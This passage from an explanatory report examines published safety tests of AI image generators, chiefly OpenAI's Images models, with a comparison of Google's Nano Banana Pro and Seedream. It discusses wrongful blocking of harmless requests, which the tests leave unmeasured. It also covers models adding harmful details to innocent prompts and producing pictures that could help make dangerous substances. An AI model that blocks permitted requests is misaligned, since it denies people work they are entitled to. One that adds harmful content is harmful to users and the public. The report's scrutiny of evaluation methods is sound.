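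Some of the apparent improvements depend on very few pictures. The extremism percentages are consistent with a set of 39 prompts, in which case the fall from 2.56 percent to zero reflects a single picture. The sexual content percentages are consistent with 193 prompts, which would mean one rule-breaking picture for Sunburst and four for Images 2.0. Sunburst did worse than its predecessor only in wrongdoing, and that difference was not significant either.

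The current model, Images 2.6, followed on 4 November. According to OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, its own system card covers the model's capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and methods for identifying AI-generated pictures.

### An outside test of Google's model

Other companies' image models handle forbidden requests in similar ways. *A Safety Report* compares Google's Nano Banana Pro with ByteDance's Seedream 4.5, a Chinese model, on the T2ISafety benchmark. Nano Banana Pro's results were safe 52 percent of the time and Seedream's 40 percent. Both models had particular trouble with violent and disturbing content.

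The report attributes part of the difference to Nano Banana Pro's "implicit sanitization", which changes prompts to produce safer pictures and closely resembles OpenAI's safe transformation. Seedream instead tends to either block a request or let it through, and when its filters fail, the pictures are often highly toxic or disturbing. This comparison gives some independent support to the idea that changing a request can limit the harm when a filter misses it.

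The 52 and 99 percent results come from different prompts and graders, so they don't show that OpenAI's system is almost twice as safe as Google's. OpenAI graded pictures against its own rules, whereas an outside benchmark applies one standard to every company. A fair ranking would need the same prompts and the same grader for both. xAI's policies and developer documentation give no test results for Grok Imagine's presets.

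### What OpenAI's tests leave out

The April and September tests contain no ordinary prompts, and OpenAI warns that the results do not represent everyday use. People make 4 billion pictures a week with its products, but almost none of them are trying to break the rules, so applying the 0.9 percent rate to every picture, which gives about 35 million a week, would overstate the number that break the rules. If one request in 10,000 resembled the test prompts, the same rate would give roughly 3,500 rule-breaking pictures a week. The real number depends mostly on how common such requests are, which OpenAI does not publish.

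Because the tests include no ordinary prompts, they also can't measure how often the model adds something harmful to an innocent request. OpenAI tested this for DALL·E 3, using harmless prompts that were likely to produce suggestive pictures. The two newer cards have no equivalent figure, so a developer can't tell whether thinking mode makes such additions more or less common. Thinking could reduce them by letting the model revise a doubtful detail, or increase them by leading to a more elaborate picture.

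OpenAI did test one kind of harmful detail that the model can supply from its own knowledge. It asked Images 2.0 for pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert found a limited number accurate enough to potentially help, so OpenAI added a biological risk filter to every input and output. For Images 2.5, OpenAI had the models write their reasoning and final answers to biology and cybersecurity questions inside a picture, then graded the answers. Neither model reached OpenAI's threshold for high risk, but it kept the biology filter as a precaution.

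The tests also don't measure how well the pictures match the request. OpenAI could have the grader compare every safe picture with its prompt and separately count those that satisfied a permitted version of the request, those that replaced it with something else, and those that were harmless only because the generator misunderstood it. All three now count equally as successes.

The largest gap in OpenAI's table is probably that it doesn't measure wrongful blocking. In instant mode, 2,427 of the 3,112 pictures were harmless, but the table counts the prompt check's verdicts only for rule-breaking pictures. The table would be the same whether the check flagged none of the requests that produced harmless pictures or half of them, and a system that blocked everything would get a perfect safety score.

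Even a low rate of wrongful blocking would affect many people. If the filters stopped one harmless picture in 1,000, they would block around 4 million a week at the current volume. The published tests can't show whether the developer whose goth aerobics show triggered the filter was unlucky or hit a common fault.

The card for Images 2.0 comes closest to this subject when it discusses the biology filter. OpenAI tested that filter on 772 pictures and found it about as precise as its text filters. Precision is the share of flagged items that break the rules, so it falls when a filter flags harmless ones. But OpenAI gives no figure, and it describes all 772 pictures as belonging to the risk category. If that is literally true, the set contained no harmless pictures for the filter to flag by mistake.

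OpenAI (2025) tracked both wrongful refusals and unsafe pictures in its March 2025 card for GPT-4o's image generator. In its safety overview of the language model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports an improvement both in answering unsafe requests safely and in avoiding refusals of harmless ones. Applying both measures to Images 2.0 would show whether thinking mode's additional pictures came with more refusals of harmless requests.
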